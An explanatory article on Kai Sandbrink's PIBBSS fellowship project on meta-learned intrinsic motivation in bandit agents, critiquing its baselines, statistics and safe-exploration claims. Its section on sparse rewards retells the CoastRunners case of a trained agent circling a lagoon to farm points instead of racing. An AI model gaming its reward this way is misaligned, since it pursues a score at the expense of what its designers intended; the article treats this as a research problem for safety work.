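# Kai Sandbrink's PIBBSS project on learned exploration, agency and AI safety

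## What was the project, and what problem did it address?

In the summer of 2022, Kai Sandbrink, a computational cognitive neuroscientist, began a project on how an artificial agent can learn to explore. Over many simulated lifetimes, the agent acquires tendencies to try certain actions, and these tendencies then steer its learning within each new lifetime. In *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024) presented the result as a model of how animals develop. Sandbrink has separately described the project as work on AI systems that explore safely.

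### Sandbrink and the 2022 fellowship

Sandbrink's *cv* lists degrees in biotechnology and mathematics at ETH Zurich and a master's in neural systems and computation, followed by an Oxford doctorate in experimental psychology from 2022 to 2026. Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, supervised the doctorate, and the University of Oxford's *Kai Sandbrink* page lists Wulfram Gerstner of EPFL in Lausanne as external supervisor. The common theme is using artificial neural networks to model how people and animals behave.

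The exploration project started at a summer fellowship run by Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), an organisation that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety and is now called Principles of Intelligence. The fellowship was the organisation's first and ran for 12 weeks, from mid-June to early September 2022. There were 14 mentors, and the organisers chose the 20 fellows from 121 applicants. In their call for applications, *PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship*, the organisers asked each fellow for a project at the intersection of their own field and AI safety, mentored by an experienced researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). About four fellows came from neuroscience and computational cognitive science and about five from philosophy; others were physicists, biologists or economists. Six had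 almost no previous exposure to AI risk, and the organisers ran a six-week reading group before the fellowship to introduce the subject. Neither Sandbrink nor the co-authors name the project's mentor in print.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Multi-arm Bandits* (2026), a set of lecture notes from McGill University, calls the feedback in RL evaluative, meaning that the reward measures only how well the chosen action turned out, not how well the others would have done. An RL agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action it may take. Many agents also keep a value function, which estimates how much reward their actions or situations will bring, and derive the policy from it.

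The simplest setting for studying this is the bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, with unknown rewards. Sandbrink used the ten-armed version from the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At the start of each run, the experimenter draws each arm's average reward at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Some arms therefore lose reward on average, most gain or lose little, and the best arm gives about 1.54 in a typical run.

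An agent can estimate an arm's value by averaging what that arm has paid. It need not store the whole history. After the nth pull of an arm, it moves the old estimate by a fraction of the surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + (payout − old estimate) / n

Deciding which arm to pull is hard while the estimates are still poor. Suppose all ten estimates start at zero, and the first arm the agent tries pays 0.3. An agent that always takes the arm with the highest estimate will pull that one again, and as long as its average stays above zero, the agent will never try the other nine, even if one of them pays 1.5. The agent therefore has to divide its pulls between exploitation, which is taking the action that looks best so far, and exploration, which is trying actions to learn about them.

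Programmers have written many rules for balancing exploration and exploitation, and two of them serve as benchmarks for Sandbrink's agent. The cruder is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent picks a random arm with a fixed probability, epsilon, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest estimate. In simulations of the ten-armed task, an agent that never explores ends up earning about 1.0 per pull, while one with epsilon set to 0.1 reaches about 1.4. But the second agent keeps choosing at random on a tenth of its pulls for as long as it runs, so it still sometimes picks arms it has already found to be bad.

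The other rule, upper confidence bound (UCB), directs exploration towards the arms about which the agent has least evidence. The agent gives every arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × √( ln t / N(a) )

Here Q(a) is the estimated value of arm a, N(a) is the number of times the agent has pulled it, t is the total number of pulls so far, and c is a constant the programmer sets to control how much the agent explores. Suppose an agent with c = 1 has pulled arm A 40 times, with an average reward of 0.9, and arm B twice, with an average reward of 0.5. Arm A scores 0.9 + 0.31 = 1.21 and arm B scores 0.5 + 1.37 = 1.87, so the agent tries B again. B's bonus shrinks with every pull, so if its average reward stays at 0.5, the agent soon returns to A.

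*Exploration and Exploitation*, a textbook chapter, also describes the score as a value estimate plus a term that depends on how often the agent has chosen the action. Because payouts do not affect the second term, Sandbrink and colleagues count it as a case of intrinsic motivation, by which they mean a push towards actions that does not depend on rewards the agent has received in its lifetime.

Neither rule accounts for the time remaining in a run or for experience of similar tasks. Exploring on the last pull is a waste because the agent can't use what it learns, yet epsilon-greedy explores as much on the last pull as on the first, and the UCB formula has no term for the time remaining. If the first arm had been the best one in every earlier run, an agent following either rule would still begin the next run as if all ten arms were equal.

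### Sparse rewards and the bonuses designers add

A bandit gives some reward on every pull, but many RL tasks give one only after a long chain of correct actions. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem, where the agent gets too little signal to learn from. Suppose an agent earns a reward only for getting through a locked door, which takes ten correct moves in a row with four options at each. An agent acting at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt returns zero and leaves the agent's estimates unchanged.

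The usual remedy is to add rewards along the way. These may be intrinsic rewards, which the agent gives itself after acting, for instance for reaching a situation it has rarely or never encountered. *Meta-learning adaptive intrinsic reward weighting for curiosity-driven reinforcement learning* (2026), a University of Cape Town thesis, describes the common approach as a weighted sum of such novelty bonuses and the task's own rewards. Designers may also reward the agent for intermediate steps, a practice known as reward shaping.

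In either case, the agent has something to maximise besides the task. In his Future of Life Institute profile, Sandbrink calls hand-crafting these signals notoriously difficult, because RL agents often find ways of collecting the reward that the researcher had not considered. For example, a bonus for novelty could keep an agent in front of a screen of random static, because every frame is new.

The best-known case of this sort comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to play it. Human players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly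 knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Sandbrink and colleagues cite the boat as evidence that hand-crafted intrinsic motivation and intrinsic rewards can make agents unpredictable. It supports that claim only by analogy, because the agent exploited the game's own score, which came from the environment, and did not give itself a bonus. The more general lesson, that a capable learner will find the gap between a reward and its purpose, also applies to intrinsic rewards. DeepMind (2020) treated the points for targets as a shaping reward, which brings the case somewhat closer to Sandbrink's concern, and noted that such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based bonus equals the change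 in some fixed score attached to each situation, so a boat that circles back to where it started gains nothing from the lap, leaving aside any discounting of later rewards. There are therefore known ways to write a safer bonus, but the designer still has to find a suitable score for every situation, and the condition rules out many bonuses that designers would like to use.

Scientists who model animals face a similar problem. RL accounts well for learning in short laboratory experiments, where the experimenter controls what counts as a reward, but no one has that control over an animal's whole lifetime. A modeller can add terms for curiosity or attraction to novelty, but each term assumes something about what drives the animal. Sandbrink and colleagues object that a model built from a few such terms will leave out other drives and the ways they interact. Animals have no one to write exploration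 bonuses for them, and they get only one life. An RL program can usually fail at a task thousands of times and start again, but an animal that explores recklessly may not survive to use what it learned. Whatever guides an animal's early exploration must therefore be partly in place before the animal first experiences reward.

### Learning how to learn

Evolution is the obvious source of such guidance, and meta-learning can imitate it. Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. The learner works on a single task in an inner loop, while a slower outer loop adjusts the learner itself so that it does better on the next task of the same family.

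Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, explain the idea with a biologist who has found a new species of insect, has measured three specimens at 16, 12 and 15 centimetres, and wants to predict the length of the next. The plain average is 14.3. Suppose, though, that the mean lengths of insect species cluster around 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3, and that individuals vary around the mean of their own species with a standard deviation of 2. Three unusually long specimens are then partly a matter of luck, and Bayes' rule, the formula for combining earlier knowledge with new evidence, puts the best estimate a little lower:

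(10/9 + 43/4) / (1/9 + 3/4) ≈ 13.8 centimetres

The 43 is the sum of the three lengths, and the 9 and 4 are the squares of the two standard deviations. The biologist must know the figures for insects in general to do this calculation.

A meta-learner can do without them. In training, a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from each input to the next, receives a few lengths from one species and predicts another, then does the same for many more species. After each batch, the outer loop adjusts the network's connection weights in the direction that would have improved its predictions. At the start, the network's predictions do not improve as it receives more lengths, so it is not yet a learning algorithm. By the end, its predictions in this example closely resemble those of Bayes' rule, and Binz and colleagues stress that it makes them with its weights frozen. The slow learning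 during training has set those weights, and the network now learns quickly about a new species through its running memory.

The same procedure works for actions. Bandit tasks replace the insect species, and total reward replaces accurate prediction. The outer loop then selects for ways of choosing arms that earn high total reward across the whole family of tasks. If one arm is always the best, the system can learn to prefer it from the first pull. When the rewards are new in each task, there is no reason to prefer any arm at the start, but the system can still learn how widely to sample and when to stop. The designer has to choose the family of tasks and the reward, but does not have to write the exploration rule.

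In OpenAI's post on the boat race, Clark and Amodei had already suggested that an agent trained on many similar games might infer a "common sense" reward function that places some value on finishing the race. They also recognized that an agent trained only on games with a small penalty for driving off the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road hardly matters when the stakes are higher. Any guidance that comes from past tasks has this weakness, including the kind Sandbrink set out to train.

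Other researchers had used an outer loop to learn an intrinsic reward function, so that people no longer had to write the bonuses by hand. In the Future of Life Institute profile, Sandbrink describes the PIBBSS project as a departure from that work. It applied meta-learning to intrinsic motivation, which affects the agent's choice before it acts, specifically to encourage safe exploration. In safe exploration, an agent learns about its environment without taking seriously harmful actions.

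### From fellowship to publication

The published paper has a different emphasis. It is described in Sandbrink's profile as a "variant" of the fellowship project that focuses on learning across human development, and it appeared in the 2024 proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference, CogSci. Sandbrink's co-authors were Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem*, who works in Oxford's psychology department; Linas Nasvytis of Harvard; Christian Schroeder de Witt, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford; and Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Oxford. In the acknowledgements, the five thank PIBBSS for the fellowship, where they say the project was conceived and its first simulations were run.

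Later in 2024, the same five authors took a shortened version to a workshop on intrinsically motivated and open-ended learning at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development* (Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues, 2024) reports the same experiments. It keeps the original abstract, which mentions a discussion of philosophical implications, but omits the discussion itself, including the passage on how motivation might stop an agent from taking dangerous actions. It also omits the thanks to PIBBSS. Someone who reads only the workshop paper would have little reason to connect it with AI safety.

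The two years between fellowship and paper were in keeping with the programme. Its organisers concluded at the end of 2022 that the fellows had made more progress than they had communicated, and suspected that academic incentives had led some of them to favour papers over quicker forum posts. Sandbrink appears to have written no post about the project on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where much AI safety research first circulates, so the public account of it comes from the two papers and the Future of Life Institute profile.

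## How does the agent learn to explore, and how well does it do?

Sandbrink's agent plays a ten-armed bandit in episodes of 100 pulls. Each choice gives equal weight to two learners, one that starts the episode with no knowledge and a neural network trained on 500,000 earlier episodes. Sandbrink and colleagues compared the combined agent with two hand-written rules, epsilon-greedy and UCB, on three tasks. It outscored both rules on two tasks and had mixed results on the third. Its lead is less certain than the published statistics suggest, partly because the comparison put the hand-written rules at a disadvantage.

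### One life at a time

In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied single-life reinforcement learning, in which the agent has one long trial without the usual resets or any human help. An example is a robot that must fetch an object from a collapsed building. The robot may know the building from before the disaster, so they start their agent with recorded experience from a related environment. They also assume that the agent can recover from any mistake.

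Sandbrink and colleagues kept the single life but removed the recorded experience. Their agent instead starts with intrinsic motivation shaped by training across earlier lives, roughly as evolution gives a newborn animal tendencies but no memories.

Within a life, the aim is to maximise the lifetime return, which is the sum of all the rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second and so on, and γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. The scores in the paper are plain totals, as if γ were 1. Training across lives then looks for the network weights, ψ, with the highest average return:

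J(ψ) = average of G over tasks drawn from a family, and over lives spent in each task

This objective follows earlier work on intrinsic rewards, including *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* by Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019). They divided each lifetime into many short episodes and showed why it matters to count rewards over the whole lifetime. In one of their grid worlds, an object's value lies between −1 and 1 and stays fixed for the lifetime. Trying the object may reduce the return from the first episode, so training that scores each episode separately penalises the attempt. Training on the lifetime return can favour it, because the agent can use what it finds in every later episode.

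Sandbrink and colleagues define intrinsic motivation as motivation that can depend on what the agent has done in its present life, but not on the rewards it got for doing it. If an animal kept performing an action that had never earned it a reward, that would be evidence of such motivation. Rewards do determine the motivation over many generations. The researchers argue that this must be so, because nothing else could make the motivation favour behaviour useful to the animal.

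### How the two learners share a choice

The extrinsic learner is a table of ten numbers, one estimated value for each arm, all reset to zero at the start of every life. It uses Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, which on a bandit means keeping a running average of the rewards from each arm. When rewards can change during a life, the learner instead moves an arm's estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, so that older rewards count for less.

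The intrinsic learner is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent network, with 64 units. On two of the three tasks, its only input is the arm that the agent chose on the previous pull. It outputs a probability for each of the ten arms. The REINFORCE algorithm trains the network by adjusting its weights after each batch of lives, so that choices that led to high returns become more likely. An extra term in training encourages the network to spread its choices, which helps to keep it from settling on one arm too early. This term fades to zero over the first 250,000 lives. The network trains on 50 million pulls in total, while the extrinsic learner has only the 100 pulls of the present life.

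A single formula combines the two:

policy = (1 − α) × extrinsic policy + α × intrinsic policy

The weight α can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Sandbrink and colleagues fixed it at 0.5, deliberately high, to make the intrinsic learner's effect easy to study. Suppose that early in a life the extrinsic learner puts all its probability on arm 3, while the intrinsic learner still spreads its probability evenly over the ten arms. Arm 3 then has a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and every other arm has 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

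These are the probabilities of an epsilon-greedy agent with epsilon set to 0.5, but the intrinsic learner can change its half of the policy during the agent's life. If it later also puts 0.9 of its probability on arm 3, the agent will pull that arm 95 percent of the time.

### Three bandit tasks

The first task is the standard ten-armed bandit, with new arms in every life. In the second, arm 1 pays about 10 per pull in every life, while the other arms average zero. In the third, the payouts can change during a life, and volatility is the chance that the experimenter redraws them after each pull. The table shows average total reward over 100 pulls. The margins are standard errors across five separately trained copies of the model, or across 100 test lives for each hand-written rule.

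| Task | Model | UCB | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh arms in each life | 87.7 ± 25.9 | 72.9 ± 3.8 | 59.9 ± 3.7 |
| Arm 1 always good | 999.9 ± 0.36 | 908.2 ± 3.2 | 532.7 ± 9.1 |
| Changing arms, 10% volatility | 47.0 ± 0.5 | 43.0 ± 5.0 | 20.0 ± 5.0 |
| Changing arms, 20% volatility | 32.0 ± 0.5 | 33.0 ± 4.0 | 18.0 ± 4.0 |
| Changing arms, 50% volatility | 12.0 ± 0.2 | 7.8 ± 4.0 | 17.0 ± 5.0 |

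On the first task, the intrinsic learner developed a schedule that nobody had programmed. Early in a life it spread its probability over all ten arms, and later it concentrated on the arm the agent was choosing most. Sandbrink and colleagues describe this as a shift from exploration to habit and compare it with how animals move from exploration to exploitation as they develop.

The network never received a reward during the agent's life, but it could still infer which arm was giving high rewards from the agent's choices, because the extrinsic learner keeps returning to such an arm. The model's average score of 87.7 supports this reading. If the intrinsic half of the policy had no information about rewards, its pulls would have averaged zero, and the other half could have scored at most about 77 in total. The intrinsic learner therefore satisfies the definition only in the sense that no reward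 reaches it directly, since information about rewards still arrives through the agent's actions.

In the workshop version, Sandbrink and colleagues compare this schedule with UCB's exploration bonus, which shrinks for the arm the agent pulls most and so stays larger for the others. They conclude that hand-written rules keep encouraging exploration after it stops being useful. That is true of the bonus alone, but a UCB agent chooses the arm with the highest sum of bonus and estimated value. Once one arm's estimated value is clearly the highest, the agent can keep pulling that arm even though the others have larger bonuses.

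### Weak opponents

Sandbrink and colleagues set epsilon to 0.5 so that epsilon-greedy would have the same "strength" of intrinsic motivation as their model. Epsilon-greedy therefore chose at random on half its pulls throughout, while the model could direct the intrinsically motivated half of its choices towards the best arm.

Sandbrink and colleagues do not calculate how much reward the agent lost by exploring with epsilon at 0.5, but it is easy to estimate. Random pulls on the first task average zero, and the best arm averages 1.54, according to a statistical table from the University of Washington. Even an agent that knew the best arm from the start would average a total of only 50 × 1.54 ≈ 77. With epsilon at 0.1, the same agent would average 90 × 1.54 ≈ 138. The McGill University notes use epsilon values of 0.1 and 0.01 on this task, and mention lowering epsilon over time. Sandbrink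 and colleagues report no results with a lower epsilon or with one that decreases over time.

An agent that never explores would probably have beaten both UCB and epsilon-greedy as they were run. If each arm gives the same reward on every pull of a life, a greedy agent whose estimates start at zero will drop any arm with a negative reward and stay with the first one with a positive reward. Such an arm gives 0.80 per pull on average, so the agent would earn about 78 over 100 pulls, against 72.9 for UCB and 59.9 for epsilon-greedy. In the textbook version, where rewards vary from pull to pull, the greedy agent eventually reaches about 1.0 per pull, and its total over 100 pulls could come close to the model's 87.7. So the result on this task doesn't show that learned exploration is better than well-chosen simple exploration, or even clearly better than none.

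An earlier experiment gives a better idea of how meta-learning compares with good hand-written rules. Meta-learning matched them on short bandits and fell behind on the longest one. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a single recurrent network that saw its rewards and made the whole choice itself. They tuned the hand-written rules separately for each version of the bandit. With ten arms and 100 pulls, their network earned 83.5, UCB 82.4, epsilon-greedy 77.4 and a purely greedy agent 77.1. Their arms paid either 1 or nothing, so these totals are not on the same scale as Sandbrink's. On the longest bandit, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, UCB earned 457.6 and the network 438.9.

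### Knowledge from earlier lives

Only the model carries anything over from one life to the next, so the second task tests something that neither hand-written rule can do. Zheng and colleagues had a similar imbalance in their main comparisons and pointed it out. The second task's result shows that inherited knowledge is useful when the world stays the same, which nobody would dispute, but it cannot show that the model explores better.

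UCB's score shows how much that knowledge is worth. UCB tries every arm once before it repeats any, so it must spend nine pulls on the other arms. Nine pulls that earn zero and 91 that earn ten would total 910, and UCB earned 908.2, so those nine pulls account for almost all of its deficit.

The model's near-perfect score of 999.9 is harder to explain. On the first pull, the extrinsic learner's estimates for all ten arms are zero, so they favour no arm. If it chose at random, the mixing formula would give arm 1 a probability of at most 0.55. At least 45 percent of lives would then lose about 10 points by starting with another arm, and the average score could not exceed 995.5. The program may have broken ties in favour of the lowest-numbered arm, which happened to be the good one. The extrinsic learner would then have scored about 1,000 without any intrinsic learner. Alternatively, the trained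 agent may have always taken the most probable arm instead of sampling from the mixed policy, so that the intrinsic learner's preference decided the first pull. Neither version of the paper specifies how the program broke ties or picked the final action.

The total therefore shows little about what the intrinsic learner contributed. The plot of the intrinsic policy itself is better evidence, and it shows the policy favouring the good arm from the first pull. This behaviour is meant to model instinctive responses such as fear and innate attraction. The experiment covers only attraction, because no arm was consistently harmful.

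### Changing payouts

For the third task, Sandbrink and colleagues gave the intrinsic learner the rewards as well as the actions, so that it could detect when the arms had changed. This breaks their own definition, since the motivation now depends directly on rewards from the present life. They reply that a signal of environmental change could replace the rewards. That may be true, but they did not test it, and such a signal would carry less information than the rewards.

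The rewards probably mattered a good deal, because the extrinsic learner adapts slowly. If it values an arm at 1.5 and the arm's payout drops to −0.5, its estimate takes 14 pulls of that arm to fall below zero, because each pull moves it only a tenth of the way towards the new payout. At 10 percent volatility, the payouts change every ten pulls on average, so much of the model's quick adjustment must have come from the network that received the rewards.

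Sandbrink and colleagues trained the model on volatilities from 0 to one third and from two thirds to 1. The tests at 10 and 20 percent fall inside that range, and the test at 50 percent falls in the gap. The model scored slightly below UCB at 20 percent and below epsilon-greedy at 50 percent. As volatility rose, the model's score fell almost as much as UCB's (35.0 points versus 35.2), though Sandbrink and colleagues write that it declined less sharply.

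The significance tests make the differences look more certain than they are. Each test compares the five copies of the model with a rule's average and treats that average as exact, but the averages have standard errors of 4 or 5 points. At 10 percent volatility, for example, the model led UCB by 4.0 points, with a reported t of 7.0, which is normally a very strong result. Including UCB's standard error of 5.0 makes the lead about 0.8 standard errors, which could easily be chance. By the same calculation, the model's lead over UCB at 50 percent volatility is about one standard error, and so is its deficit against epsilon-greedy. Only the model's leads over epsilon-greedy at 10 and 20 percent remain clear, and the handicap of random choice still applies there.

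### Statistics that do not fit together

A more basic problem is that the t values reported for the first task don't match the stated standard error. The paper uses one-sample t-tests, which divide the model's lead over a benchmark by the standard error of the model's mean. The model leads epsilon-greedy by 27.8 points and UCB by 14.8. With the stated standard error of 25.9, the t values should be about 1.1 and 0.6, and neither lead would be significant, but the paper reports 17.08 and 17.06.

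A misprint in the standard error would not be enough to explain this. Both tests use the same five model scores, so they must have the same standard error, and the first t value should be nearly twice the second. The published values would require a standard error of 1.63 in one test and 0.87 in the other, so at least one of the t values must be wrong.

The standard error of 25.9 also looks suspiciously large. With five copies of the model, it implies that their scores had a standard deviation of about 58 points. The standard error for epsilon-greedy implies a standard deviation of about 37 points between single lives under that rule. Each copy's score is an average over many lives, so the five scores should differ far less than single lives do. The true standard error may well be small and the model's lead over these two opponents real, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell, and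 they are the same in the workshop version.

### Why the learners are separate

Sandbrink and colleagues expect that an ordinary meta-RL agent, in which one network sees the rewards and makes the whole choice, would outscore theirs on the same tasks. They base this on Zheng and colleagues' finding that such an agent did better than one guided by learned intrinsic rewards, because it began each life already able to navigate the grid. Sandbrink and colleagues did not train an ordinary meta-RL agent for comparison. On the third task this would have been a small change, because the intrinsic learner already received rewards there and would have become one with α set to 1.

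They accept the lower score because they want to study how an agent learns the value of its actions from nothing, as a young animal has to. An ordinary meta-RL agent has no separate learner that starts again in each life. The separation also keeps intrinsic rewards out of the table of values, which represents only rewards from the environment. A researcher can then see whether reward or intrinsic motivation is behind a given choice, and could change one without retraining the other.

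Sandbrink's intrinsic learner probably lacks one advantage that Zheng and colleagues found for learned rewards. When they reversed the agent's controls, so that "left" moved it right and "up" moved it down, their learned reward function could still train a new agent, because it rewarded what happened in the grid rather than the moves themselves. Meta-learned policies coped badly. Like those policies, Sandbrink's intrinsic learner produces probabilities for particular actions. If the good arm in the second task moved from position 1 to position 6, the intrinsic learner would probably keep favouring arm 1, and with α fixed at 0.5 the extrinsic learner could correct only half the policy.

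The case for separation also depends on how accurate the table of values is, and neither version of the paper reports how close the estimates came to the true payouts. This matters because, in the second task, an agent that pulls arm 1 on every turn finishes with one accurate estimate and nine still at zero.

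## What does the project show about agency and safe exploration?

The project's safety argument is that an intrinsic reward reaches an agent after it has acted, so it cannot prevent the first mistake, whereas motivation influences the choice itself. The argument works for an agent that cannot plan and starts with no knowledge. But Sandbrink's experiments did not test it, because no arm of the bandit could do lasting harm, and an agent that averages two policies cannot rule an action out. On agency, the project offers an idea more than a result, namely that behaviour with several sources of motivation may have no single goal.

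### Before the action or after it

Suppose a robot that has never encountered stairs is standing at the top of a staircase, and its designer has given it an intrinsic reward that subtracts 100 points for a fall. If the robot is model-free, meaning that it stores values for actions without predicting their consequences, every action starts with a value of zero, including stepping forward. The penalty lowers the value of stepping forward only after the robot has fallen. In ordinary training the robot would start again and do better, but in a single life it may not get the chance. A tendency to avoid edges, trained across earlier lives, would make the robot less likely to step forward even the first time. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that, in a model-free agent, only motivation that takes effect before an action can prevent a dangerous one.

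The difference partly disappears in an agent that plans. A robot with a model of the world can predict the fall and the penalty, and stay where it is. The intrinsic reward then affects the choice before the robot falls, provided the model is right about a kind of fall the robot has never experienced.

Even without planning, the contrast is less sharp than it looks. Butlin, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, notes in the slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that in model-free training a reward changes the network only after it has produced its output, which supports the point about timing. But Butlin also likens a trained network's action values to feelings of motivation, and a learned value influences the next choice before the action is taken. A table of values carried over from earlier lives would therefore protect the robot too. An intrinsic penalty for each step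 towards the edge would also protect it, by giving it a chance to turn back. The argument is strongest where values start at zero and the fatal action comes without warning.

### Telling the two motives apart

The second claim for the design is that it makes behaviour easier to interpret. An agent with intrinsic rewards learns a single set of values that combines them with extrinsic rewards. If an arm gives a reward of 1 and a novelty bonus adds 2, the agent learns a value of about 3, and a researcher can't recover the two parts from that total. Sandbrink's agent has separate extrinsic and intrinsic learners, so a researcher can calculate how much each contributed to a choice. If the extrinsic learner gives arm 4 a probability of 0.1, the intrinsic learner gives it 0.7, and the two have equal weight, the agent pulls the arm with probability 0.4, of which 0.35 comes from the intrinsic learner.

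Separating the learners could help someone investigate why an agent keeps doing something that has never earned it a reward. It would show which learner favoured the action, but not why, because the intrinsic learner is still a neural network rather than a readable table. The separation is also imperfect. The intrinsic learner picks up information about rewards from the agent's choices, so a choice that looks intrinsic late in the agent's life may have originated in reward. Sandbrink and colleagues did not test whether the separation helps predict or correct what the agent does.

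### No arm could do lasting harm

In all three bandit tasks, a bad pull loses the agent some points, but nothing ends its run early or removes any of the ten arms. The experimenters measured total reward and did not define any action as harmful, so they had no measure of safety. Their conclusion that adaptive motivation can "yield safe exploration policies" therefore goes beyond their results, which are about how efficiently the agent explores.

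In a dangerous version of the task, training would also involve risky exploration. Within a life, the agent tries arms to find out what kind of world it is in, while across lives the training algorithm tries different ways of behaving to find out which earn the most. To learn from rewards that an arm is lethal, the network has to pull it in some of those earlier lives. That is acceptable in a simulation, as long as the simulation has the same dangers as the real world, but it would not be acceptable for a robot that had to do all its training among people.

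The training objective also averages over lives, so it can favour a habit that occasionally causes disaster. Suppose a disaster loses the agent 1,000 points and a risky habit causes one disaster per thousand lives. The habit loses 1 point per life on average, so if it also brings in 2 extra points per life, training will favour it. Another weakness is that the agent learns to explore in ways that increase whatever reward the designer chose, which gives it no reason to look for evidence that the reward is wrong.

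### An average cannot forbid an action

Sandbrink and colleagues do not discuss whether their agent could refuse an action outright, but the formula that combines the two learners implies that it could not. Suppose one of the ten arms is lethal and the intrinsic learner has learned to give it a probability of zero. At the start of a life the extrinsic learner knows nothing, and if it chooses evenly among the arms, it gives the lethal one a probability of 0.1. With α at 0.5, the agent's probability of pulling that arm is:

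0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05

One life in 20 would end on the first pull. Reducing the risk to one in a million would require an α of 0.99999, which would leave the extrinsic learner almost no influence. The problem is worse if the harmful arm gives a high reward, as it might when the reward doesn't account for the harm. Once the extrinsic learner has settled on that arm, the agent pulls it at least half the time, whatever the intrinsic learner does.

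Sandbrink and colleagues suggest that α could fall over an agent's lifetime or that training could set it. A falling α would weaken the protection. An α that rose to 1 in dangerous situations would provide that protection, but it would also discard what the extrinsic learner had learned about the safe arms.

Multiplying the policies would work better. The agent would multiply the two probabilities for each arm and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Here is an example with three arms:

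| | Harmful arm | Safe arm A | Safe arm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Intrinsic policy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Product, rescaled | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The product excludes the harmful arm and keeps the extrinsic learner's preference for A over B. However, the output layer of Sandbrink's network never produces an exact zero, so a designer would need to add a cut-off. The extrinsic learner would also gain a veto and could end exploration by putting all its probability on one arm. A mistaken veto would be permanent, because the agent would never try the arm and discover the mistake.

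### Why a safe agent must leave some things untried

A mathematical result suggests that an agent in a dangerous world has to accept limits of this kind. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Optimal here means doing as well as possible from the agent's current situation, even if that is a trap. They assume that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, they prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent.

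If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent with normal powers in the real world could always find a way to destroy itself.

The proof relies on possible environments that the agent can't rule out. For example, if the agent gives up on some course of action after 1,000 attempts, there is a possible environment, identical to the real one so far, in which attempt 1,001 brings maximal reward for ever. An agent with the guarantee has to allow for that environment, so it can never stop trying any course of action. If one of the things it tries has a 1 percent chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent.

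The theorem does not apply to Sandbrink's agent, which gets 100 pulls and has no such guarantee, but it does support the idea of giving an agent prior reasons to leave some options untried. Cohen and colleagues show how an agent might reasonably stop exploring. In their example, one option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or never gives anything. Under the beliefs they give the agent, trying the second option once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent does better to stay with the safe option, even though it may miss a better one.

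Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to defer. Sandbrink's intrinsic learner is a little like a built-in mentor, but the extrinsic learner can also explore by itself. Cohen and colleagues would prefer a mentor who blocks dangerous actions as they arise, but they doubt that a mentor could always recognise them, because mentors may avoid some dangers only because they have never thought of them. An inherited veto has the same limit, since training can prepare it only for dangers that resemble those in earlier lives.

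### Is the learner the whole animal?

If animals combine inherited tendencies with learned values, as Sandbrink's agent does, it is not obvious whether the RL agent corresponds to the whole animal or only part of it. Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard RL textbook, and colleagues have argued that it corresponds to only a part. The environment contains food and predators but sends no reward signal, so the animal's brain has to produce one. On this view, the RL agent is a homunculus, a small agent inside the animal's mind that tries to maximise whatever reward signal the rest of the mind supplies.

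Sandbrink and colleagues concede that their model arguably supports this view, because the extrinsic learner is only one part of their agent. They reply that animals themselves have to learn from experience how to reach valuable outcomes, and that value for an animal is not wholly subjective. Food, for example, keeps an animal alive whatever signal its brain attaches to eating. This is a good answer to the claim that animals do not face the RL problem, but it does not settle whether they solve it with an inner component of the kind Barto describes.

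In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that a system is an agent only if it has learned to produce outputs because they affect what it encounters next and so contribute to later success. Goals in this sense belong to whole systems, because whole systems interact with the environment. A part, such as the heart, can have a function without having a goal. This favours treating the whole animal, rather than a homunculus inside it, as the agent.

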